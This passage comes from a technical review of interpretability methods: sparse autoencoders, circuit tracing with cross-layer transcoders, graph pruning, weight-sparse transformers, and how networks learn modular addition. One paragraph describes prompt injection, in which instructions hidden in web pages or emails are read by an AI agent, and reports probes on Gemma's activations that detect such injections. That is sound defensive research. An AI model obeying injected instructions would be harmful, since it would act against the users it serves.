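The number of active latents grows with the length of a text. To address this, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the activations of all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and train an SAE on the averages. If features add linearly, the average contains each feature at its average strength. In a turn of 200 tokens, a feature active on every token keeps its full strength, while one active on a single token shrinks to 1/200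 of its strength.

In one example, a model claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The strongest latents of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Anthropic reports that a language model judged the turn-averaged latents to be the more complete description of a turn in 77% of comparisons. But they were worse for picking out the right turn from ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for ordinary latents, which often identify particular words. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

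### Slow is not the same as gradual

Many features of language, such as plural nouns or the first word of a sentence, last only a token or two, and their latents should switch on and off just as quickly. Most of these designs allow such latents, in the novel code, in the unconstrained 80% or at low values of λ. Turn-averaged SAEs do not, because a feature that marks a single decisive word nearly disappears when averaged over the whole turn.

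Event boundaries are harder to handle, because a feature can last a long time and still end abruptly. For example, a topic can hold for 200 tokens and then change at a heading. Slow feature analysis penalises the square of each change, so a single jump from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while ten steps of 0.1 add only 0.1 in total. It therefore favours gradual changes over sudden ones, even if the text changed suddenly. Cosine similarity has the same tendency. If a code turns by 90° in one step, the similarity is 1 below its maximum, but if it turns by 9° in each of ten steps, the shortfalls total only 0.12.

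A Persistent SAE can also blur a boundary because its latents' states decay slowly. With λ = 0.99, a latent's state still has 82% of its strength 20 tokens after its topic ends. Latents for the new topic can activate immediately, so for a while the code describes both topics. The attention layer in Temporal Feature Analysis has no fixed rate of decay and can stop attending to an old event at once, which may be why its codes for stories form separate blocks.

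In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. Luo and colleagues had Gemma read records of another model's work as an agent, trained probes to detect injections at the end of the untrusted text, and applied them up to 350 tokens later. Probes on fast latents and ordinary SAEs were the most accurate at the end of the untrusted text, but their accuracy then fell towards chance. Probes on slow latents were less accurate at first but kept more of the signal.

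Some of that memory comes from the method, because a state with λ = 0.999 retains 70% of its strength after 350 tokens whether or not the model's activations still contain the information. To test whether the slow latents affect Gemma's answers, the team asked it if an injection had occurred and moved its activation along directions built from different sets of latents. Directions built from the slow latents had the largest and most consistent effect. Gemma's judgement is therefore sensitive to those directions, but the experiment did not test whether they influence the agent that had read the injected text.

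## Assumptions built into circuit tracing

Circuit tracing tries to recover how one feature leads to another, which a dictionary does not show because it only lists features a network may represent. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a version developed at Anthropic. This version replaces part of a language model with a sparse imitation and produces an attribution graph, a map of how the imitation's latents affect one another on a single prompt.

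### Replacing the MLP layers

A transformer alternates between attention layers and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, and the MLP layers process each token separately. Each layer reads from a running vector called the residual stream and adds its output to that vector. SAEs can describe the residual stream before and after an MLP layer, but not the computation in between. An SAE feature usually involves many neurons, each with its own non-linear response, so the feature's effect on later features depends on what else is active.

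Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid this problem with a transcoder, which predicts an MLP layer's output from its input using sparsely active latents. Each active latent adds a fixed vector, scaled by the latent's activation, to the predicted output.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer m is

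ŷₘ = Σ Dₖₘaₖ, summed over all layers k up to m.

Here aₖ holds the strengths of the latents that read at layer k, and Dₖₘ holds the vectors they write to layer m. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions plus a penalty for each latent of

λ tanh(c‖d‖a),

where a is the latent's strength, d is all its decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants. The tanh function levels off at 1, so for strongly active latents the penalty is close to a count.

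A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) assumes linearity because it adds up the contributions of its latents, and its training penalty adds an assumption of sparsity. The cross-layer design also favors simplicity. Models often amplify the same feature across several layers, and a CLT can represent the whole sequence with one latent. For a prompt about countries and capitals, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders (PLTs), which imitate each layer separately.

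The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents. Of these, 88 were active per token, and the normalised error was about 11.5%. A CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

Replacing all the MLP layers with the CLT produces a replacement model, which is supposed to explain the original. In the 18-layer case, the two models' most likely next tokens differed on 50% of test prompts. This is a fairly hard test, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

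### Freezing one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt to match the original model more closely. They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the divisors that rescale activations. They also add an error term wherever the CLT's prediction differs from the real MLP output.

The local model's output matches the original exactly, but this would be true of any CLT, however poor, because the error term makes up the difference. We can tell whether the two models work in a similar way only by comparing how they respond to changes. Suppose an MLP outputs 3 and the CLT predicts 2, so the error term is 1. If we change the input so that the MLP would output 5 and the CLT predicts 2.5, the error term stays at 1 and the local model gives 3.5 instead of 5.

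Once these parts are frozen, the only non-linear steps left are the latents' own thresholds. The direct effect of a source latent s on a target latent t is then

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t),

where aₛ is the source's strength and w measures how well the vectors it writes match the one the target reads. In the simplest case, w is the dot product of the source's summed decoder vectors and the target's encoder vector. If these are (0.5, 0.5) and (1, −0.2), then w is 0.4, and a source of strength 2 has an edge of 0.8 to the target. When information moves between tokens, w also includes the effect of the frozen attention.

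Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to latents that promote the letters D, A and G in the right positions. These lead to latents that promote "DAG".

Freezing attention makes the edges linear, but the graph then leaves out how the attention patterns were computed. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the head attended to it. In the line-break task, attention heads compare the character count with the line width, and the graph would leave out this comparison, which is the central step.

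The method also uses sparsity to decide which latents to examine, since by default it includes only active ones. But inactive latents can matter. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" latents that are inactive when it recognises a name such as Michael Jordan, and explaining why it answers a question about Jordan requires explaining what turned them off. Ameisen and colleagues found these latents by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

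Each graph covers one prompt, so treating it as an explanation of a general ability assumes that the same latents play the same role in other prompts. The direct weights between latents do not depend on the prompt, but they are not a reliable guide to a general circuit. All latents share the residual stream, so two latents can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues checked the weights of 1,000 latents on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion connected latents that were never active together.

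Researchers can filter out much of the interference between latents by giving more importance to pairs that are often active together. But this filter would also hide a latent that always suppresses another, because those two would never be active together.

### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and scale the weights of the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights, and a node's influence is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the output. They then keep enough of the most influential nodes to account for about 80% of the influence, and the edges that account for about 98% of what remains.

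This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The loss shows up in the completeness score, which measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from nodes in the graph, rather than from error terms or discarded nodes. For one acronym prompt, the results were as follows:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
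| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning is a search heuristic that makes a graph small enough to read. Ameisen and colleagues call their pruning thresholds arbitrary. Treating the pruned graph as the mechanism adds a simplicity assumption, that a few paths account for most of the computation.

Suppose one path carries 0.40 of an effect and sixty others carry 0.01 each, for a total of 1. A cut-off of 0.02 per edge removes all sixty small paths, leaving a one-path circuit that has lost 60% of the effect. A rule that keeps 80% of the total would return 41 paths, and its choice among the sixty equal ones would be arbitrary. The same computation can look simple or complicated depending on the rule, so the size of a pruned graph isn't direct evidence of how simple the network is.

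Earlier automated methods could make the first of these errors. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, works backwards from the output, testing each edge in turn and removing it if the output changes by less than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.02, ACDC would remove sixty edges whose removals each change the output by 0.01, because it compares each new circuit with the previous one. ACDC also has to run the model for every test, and Ameisen and colleagues note that this led others to estimate the effects from gradients.

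In 2026, researchers proposed circuit discovery with provable guarantees, using formal verification to cover every input in a chosen region instead of a sample. The method can guarantee that the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the network's throughout the region, and that this remains true when the discarded parts take any values in a given range. It can also guarantee minimality, for example that removing any one part would break the agreement. These guarantees rule out hidden exceptions within the region but don't cover inputs outside it. They also depend on the tolerance, so the one-path circuit above would pass if a loss of 60% were allowed.

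### Grouping latents by hand

After pruning, researchers label the remaining latents and combine similar ones into groups called supernodes. In the acronym example, three latents respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. All three promote the letter D, so Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one unit. Grouping them assumes that their differences do not matter for the prompt.

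Such groups of latents are needed partly because of feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent active on all of them. They found none, and larger CLTs had even more specific latents. No automatic method produced all the groups they needed, so the final diagrams depend partly on a researcher's judgement.

Labels can also be wrong. In two-digit addition, the team could check each latent on all 10,000 possible problems, and they found that they had mislabelled several when they relied on ordinary text. For example, they had labelled one latent as representing any sum that ends in 5, but it represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

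Part of the difficulty comes from the encoder. Before the threshold, a latent's value is a weighted sum of its inputs, so its values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must have the same total as its values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the latent is active on both of the first two problems, it must be active on at least one of the others. A latent therefore cannot detect "the sum is 5" in a single step from the separate numbers. The CLT must use intermediate latents for particular combinations, which Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features. The model's own neurons have the same limitation, so the model may also use such intermediate steps, but a dictionary with far more latents than the model has neurons can divide them differently.

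### Changing the latents

Researchers test a graph by changing some latents in the original model and checking whether others respond as the graph predicts. Across 20 prompts, one latent's predicted influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first latent. The graphs are therefore useful for choosing which effects to investigate, although they don't predict each effect accurately.

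A stricter test compares the whole internal state of the local replacement model with that of the original after the same change is made to both. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over later layers, which affects long chains of reasoning in a graph more than single steps.

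The tests also share some assumptions with the graph. Ameisen and colleagues froze attention during the interventions, so the tests could not detect effects on where the model attends. Freezing attention also makes a change to one latent almost certain to affect the next latent as the edge between them predicts, so the tests are informative mainly about whether the effect continues through further latents to the output.

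For the problem 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the team suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added two numbers ending in 9. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should then have given 92, as if both numbers ended in 6, but Haiku answered 91. These results are stronger evidence for separate size and last-digit paths than for a detailed account of how the last digit is computed.

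### An incentive to skip steps

CLTs can shorten a graph by merging repeated steps, but they may also leave out steps that the model needs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post from February 2026, argues that the training loss rewards these omissions.

An active latent can write to extra layers with little added penalty. Suppose a latent has strength 1, each of its decoder vectors has length 1, and λ and c are both 1. Writing to one layer incurs a penalty of tanh(1), or 0.76. Writing to four layers only doubles the length of the joined decoder vector, so the penalty is tanh(2), or 0.96. Four separate latents that each write to one layer would incur a total penalty of 3.05. If an early latent can predict what several later layers will output, the loss therefore favours using it, even if the model computes those outputs from intermediate results.

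The post demonstrates this with a hand-built network that takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer has four neurons that detect the two differences:

- ReLU(a − b − 1) and ReLU(b − a − 1)
- ReLU(c − d − 1) and ReLU(d − c − 1)

One neuron in the second layer adds up the first layer's outputs and subtracts 1, so it is active only if both differences are present.

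A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used no latents in the second layer. Instead, four first-layer latents each activated on one of the four inputs that make the answer true and wrote the answer directly to the second layer's output, so the CLT replaced a two-step computation with a lookup table. PLTs also reconstructed the outputs perfectly, but their second-layer latent read the intermediate results, as the network does.

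The toy case does not show how often the problem occurs in language models, where listing every combination of inputs would be impossible. The post therefore looks for signs of it in two real models.

In GPT-2 small, a CLT had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later layers, while similarly trained PLTs had about the same number in each layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, almost all of the CLT's contribution to the output came from the first two layers, while the PLTs' contribution was spread roughly evenly over the model's depth. Both results fit the argument, but they would also occur if the CLT had correctly merged features that persist through many layers. The Gemma comparison also used transcoders from different developers, so other differences in training could have contributed.

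Gemma completes a line of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The PLT graph for this completion includes latents that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. These latents were active on 11 of 20 new lists of verbs and on none of 20 control texts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The CLT graph had no counterpart to these latents and suggested that Gemma had simply memorised the text.

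The intervention is good evidence that Gemma uses information about verb form missing from the CLT graph, but it does not establish that the whole PLT graph is correct. The post acknowledges that the CLT might be right about memorisation and that PLTs can also be unfaithful.

One commenter on the post suggested testing the toy CLT on inputs other than +1 and −1, because an unfaithful circuit matters mainly when it makes wrong predictions about new inputs. A co-author agreed that the test would be useful but replied that two circuits can give the same answers on every input and still work differently, since there are, for example, several ways to multiply two numbers. Another commenter interpreted the licence case as a CLT that had missed one feature. The reply was that the loss makes such omissions systematic.

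The post suggests penalizing each decoder vector separately, so that one latent writing to four layers incurs about the same penalty as four latents. Someone who tried a similar penalty on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active latents were distributed across layers. The penalty also made decoder lengths vary more, which complicated training. The result is informal, but it suggests that the shape of the penalty may not be the only cause. Another option is to limit each latent to a few nearby layers, though latents could still skip steps within that range.

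Ameisen and colleagues had already described a possible example. For an analogy about Copenhagen and Denmark, per-layer transcoders (PLTs) showed latents for the city and the country reinforcing each other through several layers. The shorter graph from the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) did not include this interaction. If it also happens in the original model, the CLT graph is unfaithful.

### Finding a known circuit in GPT-2

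Researchers can evaluate circuit tracing by applying it to a behaviour already studied by other methods. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it.

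Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 latents, of which 79 were active at a time. Its replacement model predicted 59% of tokens correctly by Goodfire's measure. This is close to the 50% in the original study, although the two tests used different models and texts.

The CLT found latents related to the task without the special experiments that the earlier work had required. But some of the most influential ones behaved differently from the known neurons. The top latent for one possible answer promoted years above 12, especially those above 60, whatever the starting year. Another contributed only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11. One influential latent promoted small numbers, which are usually wrong answers in this task. Goodfire also found a latent that promoted even numbers after odd starting years and was active in phrases such as "pros and cons".

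The narrow latents look like entries in a lookup table. This resembles what happened in the toy network, but Goodfire did not test whether the latents replaced intermediate steps. A large dictionary could also have split a general feature into narrow cases. Goodfire chose the latents from a single prompt with the starting year 11, which favours latents specific to that year. Choosing them from many prompts might give a circuit closer to the known one.

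Researchers can also trace circuits without a trained replacement. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents and use them directly for circuit tracing. Ameisen and colleagues had found CLT latents easier to interpret than neurons, even after ignoring the neurons' weak activations. Using neurons removes the risk that a replacement learns a different computation, but researchers still have to decide which neurons and connections to leave out.

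### Training a network to have small circuits

The methods so far apply sparsity to a model after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained the model itself to have few connections. They set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 non-zero in the sparsest models. They also limited the activations, allowing only about a quarter at each point to be non-zero.

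The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss below a target when they replaced each of the remaining nodes with its average activation. A node is a very small unit, such as a neuron or a channel that reads from the residual stream, and an edge is a single non-zero weight. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted ordinary code equally well.

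One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another distinguishes double quotes from single ones. Later in the model, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have only 41 edges in total, including those outside the circuit, so researchers could plausibly have found the circuit without knowing the task.

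A second circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. Two brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in forty give only 0.05, less than one bracket in ten. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. They had not used this behaviour to find the circuit, so the correct prediction is better evidence for the circuit than its small size.

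Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Even in small models, harder tasks involved concepts spread over several nodes. The team thinks this approach is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model.

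They also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse model together with linear "bridges" that translate the sparse model's activations into the dense model's. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark greatly increased the dense model's probability of using the other type. A similar test on when to end a line with a colon had a weaker effect. These results show that the models share some information, but not that they use the same circuits.

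### Small circuits that the model does not use

Weight-sparse models still require pruning, which can introduce its own errors. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

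Drori then used the pruning method to look for a circuit for a nonsense task. The model was supposed to predict "is" after a sentence about a boy or man and "when" after one about a girl or woman. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. A small, accurate circuit can therefore exist even for a behaviour the model never learned.

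In another task, the model had to choose a pronoun for the first of two people. Drori pruned it using only examples in which the two had different genders. A circuit could solve these examples by following the first person's gender or by reversing the second person's. On new examples in which both had the same gender, the original model still chose correctly 81% of the time, so it could not have relied on the second method. But many pruning runs produced circuits that almost always failed on these new examples, which shows that those runs had found a different solution from the one the model used.

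Normalisation may be one reason a pruned circuit can favour the correct answer more strongly than the full model does. Suppose the residual stream has a length of 10 and a component of 1 pointing towards the correct answer. Dividing by the length gives 0.1. If pruning cuts the length to 2 and the component to 0.5, the result rises to 0.25, even though half of the useful signal is gone. Freezing the divisors at their original values prevents this. Doing so produced much larger circuits, and it improved the results on same-gender examples in a larger model but made them worse in a smaller one.

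Pruning can also remove nodes that cancel each other out. If two nodes contribute +3 and −3, removing both leaves the output unchanged, even though each has a large effect. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition suggested removing different subsets of the pruned nodes, as VPD does, which would expose such pairs.

Drori's results cast doubt on the pruning method, not on the training of weight-sparse models. They also do not apply directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Drori set removed activations to zero instead of to their averages. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones.

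Studying the weights directly reduces the dependence on pruning for a particular task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests explanations of single weights and finds that they work for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense ones. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead looks for sparse structure in the weights of existing dense models, as parameter decomposition also aims to do.

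## Learned algorithms that are neither short nor unique

Pruning a circuit makes more sense if the network computes its answer in a few steps. To find out whether networks do this, researchers have worked out in detail how some of them solve arithmetic problems. These cases test two expectations behind the search for circuits: that a network's computation has a short description, and that networks trained on the same task compute the answer in the same way.

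### Clock and pizza

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a clock face p is 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on this task had learned a trigonometric method, now known as the clock algorithm. It computes 10 + 3 as follows:

1. Place each number on a circle. 10 lies at 300°, or (0.5, −0.87), and 3 lies at 90°, or (0, 1).
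2. Add the angles, using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The result is (0.87, 0.5), which lies at 30°.
3. Score each possible answer c by cos(30° × (10 + 3 − c)). The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbour 2 scores 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

Networks usually combine several circles. On a circle with frequency k, moving from one number to the next covers k/p of a full turn. With p = 59 and a single circle of frequency 1, the correct answer would score 1 and an answer that is off by one would score 0.994. One trained network used the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. If all four circles count equally, the correct answer scores 4 in total and an answer that is off by one scores −1.4.

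The second step requires multiplication, which attention can perform. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks with fixed attention, where the rest of the network receives only the average of the two positions. For 10 and 3, the average is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15°, half the angle of the correct answer. The averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and doubling the line's angle gives the angle of the sum. A network can do this approximately with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

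Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm because each answer occupies a pair of opposite slices of the disc. It scores an answer as the clock algorithm does, but multiplies the score by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, where a and b are the inputs. This factor is near zero when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, so the algorithm fails for those pairs. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. Circles with other frequencies can compensate because they put different pairs opposite each other.

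The evidence came from networks trained with p = 59, all of which had learned the task perfectly. When only one circle at a time was kept in a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores and the clock formula about 75%. A network with ordinary attention behaved more like a clock, because its scores for correct answers depended little on the difference between the inputs. Networks trained with intermediate levels of attention showed an abrupt switch between the two types, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched to the clock.

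Many networks fitted neither description clearly. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and 6–12% of those with two to four layers, met the team's criterion for circular number representations. The criterion is strict, so failing it doesn't prove that a network uses a different algorithm. However, some of the networks that failed it arranged numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

### What the neurons compute

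The clock algorithm describes a network's inputs and outputs at each stage, but it does not explain how a layer of ReLU neurons produces the required products. Nanda and colleagues ran the MLP on every pair of inputs and showed that its output matched the trigonometric formula. A later hypothesis was that the neurons approximate squares, which can be combined into products because xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

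Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, arrived at a third account, in which the neurons together approximate an integral. They studied the fixed-attention network, so their result does not directly explain the original one. Almost every neuron responded mainly to one frequency. Apart from a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs, neuron i computes ReLU(cos(s + φᵢ)), where s is half the angle of the sum and φᵢ is an offset specific to the neuron. It then adds to the score of each answer in proportion to cos(θ + 2φᵢ), where θ is the angle of that answer. The doubled offset matters because of the identity

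∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(θ + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − θ),

where the integral runs over a full circle. The right-hand side is the clock's score, up to a constant. Each neuron corresponds to one rectangle in an approximation of the area under the curve.

Each neuron promotes the same answers whatever the sum is, and only the strength of its contribution changes. Someone who inspected neurons one by one could therefore find hundreds of crude rules and miss the integral. But the integral summarises in one line most of what the MLP's roughly 131,000 weights do.

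The summary is also accurate. In the main network, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3–5%. Yip and colleagues could prove an error limit of 48–70% for all inputs without running the network on each one. This limit is loose, but a brute-force check, which gives no explanation of the network, could not have produced it. The account covers many networks, though not all. Of the 151 networks they trained from different random starts, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. Within these, the integral was accurate to within 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

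The random start also affects which frequencies a network uses. Most of the 151 networks had three to five main frequencies, spread roughly evenly over all possible values. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute this choice to competition between frequencies within each neuron. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned grows fastest and displaces the others. Each neuron then gives a noisy signal, but the neurons' offsets are spread evenly around the circle, so most of the noise cancels when the signals are combined.

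It is less obvious why training finds trigonometric solutions at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that a network that can represent such a solution won't necessarily learn it, and tries to derive the learned solution from statistics of the training data. Without such an explanation, researchers can't infer from this task that training will produce similarly compact solutions on other tasks.

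### One algorithm or several

If the clock and pizza are different algorithms, they contradict the claim in *Zoom In* that similar circuits appear in different models. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that they are different. They examined the inputs to the neurons just after attention. By this point, a clock network should have added the angles, so its activations should form a circle. A pizza network should have only averaged the positions, which gives a filled disc. Both kinds of network formed a disc. For each frequency, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, even in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published.

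The team also trained 703 networks of each design and found that their neurons had very similar offsets. The team concludes that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. This larger comparison assumes that each neuron's input is a sum of two cosines, one for each number, so it could miss neurons that work differently.

An earlier result from Yip and colleagues may help to reconcile the two studies. The final scores of their pizza network fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula (R² of 0.98 versus 0.86). Its neurons also responded weakly at twice their main frequency, which compensated for the pairs on which the pizza algorithm fails. A network with a pizza-like mechanism can therefore produce clock-like scores, so the scores are weak evidence about which algorithm produced them.

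In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), the proposed common ground is a looser version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem says that remainders can identify a number. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but each frequency still narrows down the answer. Suppose the answer is 20, and neurons at each frequency respond to it and to the two nearest numbers on either side of it on their circle:

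- At frequency 12, these numbers are 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.
- At frequency 18, they are 33, 56, 20, 43 and 7.

The only number in both groups is 20. Neurons in a trained network respond to wider ranges and with varying strength, so the network needs a few more frequencies. McCracken and colleagues show that the number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of p.

This template fits all the network designs tested, including one that receives the two numbers side by side and represents them on a doughnut-shaped surface. It fits them all partly because it leaves out how each network combines the numbers. A more general description covers more networks but predicts less about each one, so whether networks learn "the same algorithm" depends on which details the description includes.

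The same disagreement arose over networks that combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, one team extended the trigonometric method to this task, but a second team trained networks under identical conditions and found that the networks used a different method based on subgroups.

### Arithmetic in language models

Language models also learn to add, but from text that contains much besides arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, using short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activation of one component at a time with its activation on another prompt and measured how the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, the resulting circuit retained 96% of the model's performance when they replaced all activations outside it with averages. In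 the second half of the model, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough for each type of calculation.

Many of these neurons followed narrow rules. One was active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and promoted answers in that range. Others responded to even numbers or to a particular range of the first number. The team wrote a list of such rules and counted a neuron as following a rule if the prompts that activated it overlapped enough with those the rule predicted. This method matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule.

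To test whether the rules matter, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on prompts covered by the rule fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched a prompt's rules brought accuracy close to zero, even early in training. When Llama3-8B gave wrong answers, it had at least as many matching neurons as when it gave correct ones, but together they promoted the correct answer slightly less. The researchers call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", in which many independent rules each add a little support for an answer.

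A list of rules can describe any calculation on a finite set of inputs, so finding one that works is weak evidence on its own. This result is informative because fairly few neurons were enough, their rules were recognisable, and removing those neurons did the most damage on the prompts where damage was predicted. But the researchers chose the types of rule, and acknowledge that their choice may reflect human categories more than the model's.

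In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe the computation differently. They found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalised helix, which combines a line with circles. On a circle with a period of 10, for example, 27 and 37 share a position, but they differ in position along the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add using a version of the clock algorithm, which combines the helices of the two numbers into the helix of the answer. Their interventions supported a role for the helix in addition and subtraction, and they also used it to model the inputs of individual neurons.

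The two accounts could describe the same neurons. Suppose a neuron computes cos(36° × (a + b − 5)) and is active only when the result exceeds 0.9. It is then active only when the sum ends in 5, because sums ending in 4 or 6 give 0.81 and the rest give less. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a rule about the last digit, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would explain it as reading a point on a circle. Nikankin and colleagues consider trigonometric features a partial view of the mechanism, and say its rules may rely on them.

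The trigonometric account and the account based on an unordered collection of rules still differ on whether the rules form one algorithm. In the integral that Yip and colleagues found, the errors cancel only if the neurons' offsets and outputs match, whereas an unordered collection of rules doesn't need them to match. Finding such a match in a language model would therefore support the trigonometric account more than the shape of the number representation can. The answer could also differ between parts of one calculation. Ameisen and colleagues found one path for the last digit of a sum and others for its approximate size, and these may work differently.

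### More than one faithful explanation

The disputes so far might end with better measurements, but some explanations fit a network equally well even when every activation is known. Suppose a network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to decide whether exactly one of them is 1. It has four neurons:

- ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), which the network adds together
- ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a + b − 1), from which it takes the first minus twice the second

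One pair of neurons compares the inputs and the other counts them, but both give 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. The network averages the two results and outputs "yes" if the average is above 0.25. If we switch off either pair, the other still gives the correct answer for all four input combinations, but neither pair works if it loses a neuron. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit would therefore have two equally good answers, each with two neurons and none in common.

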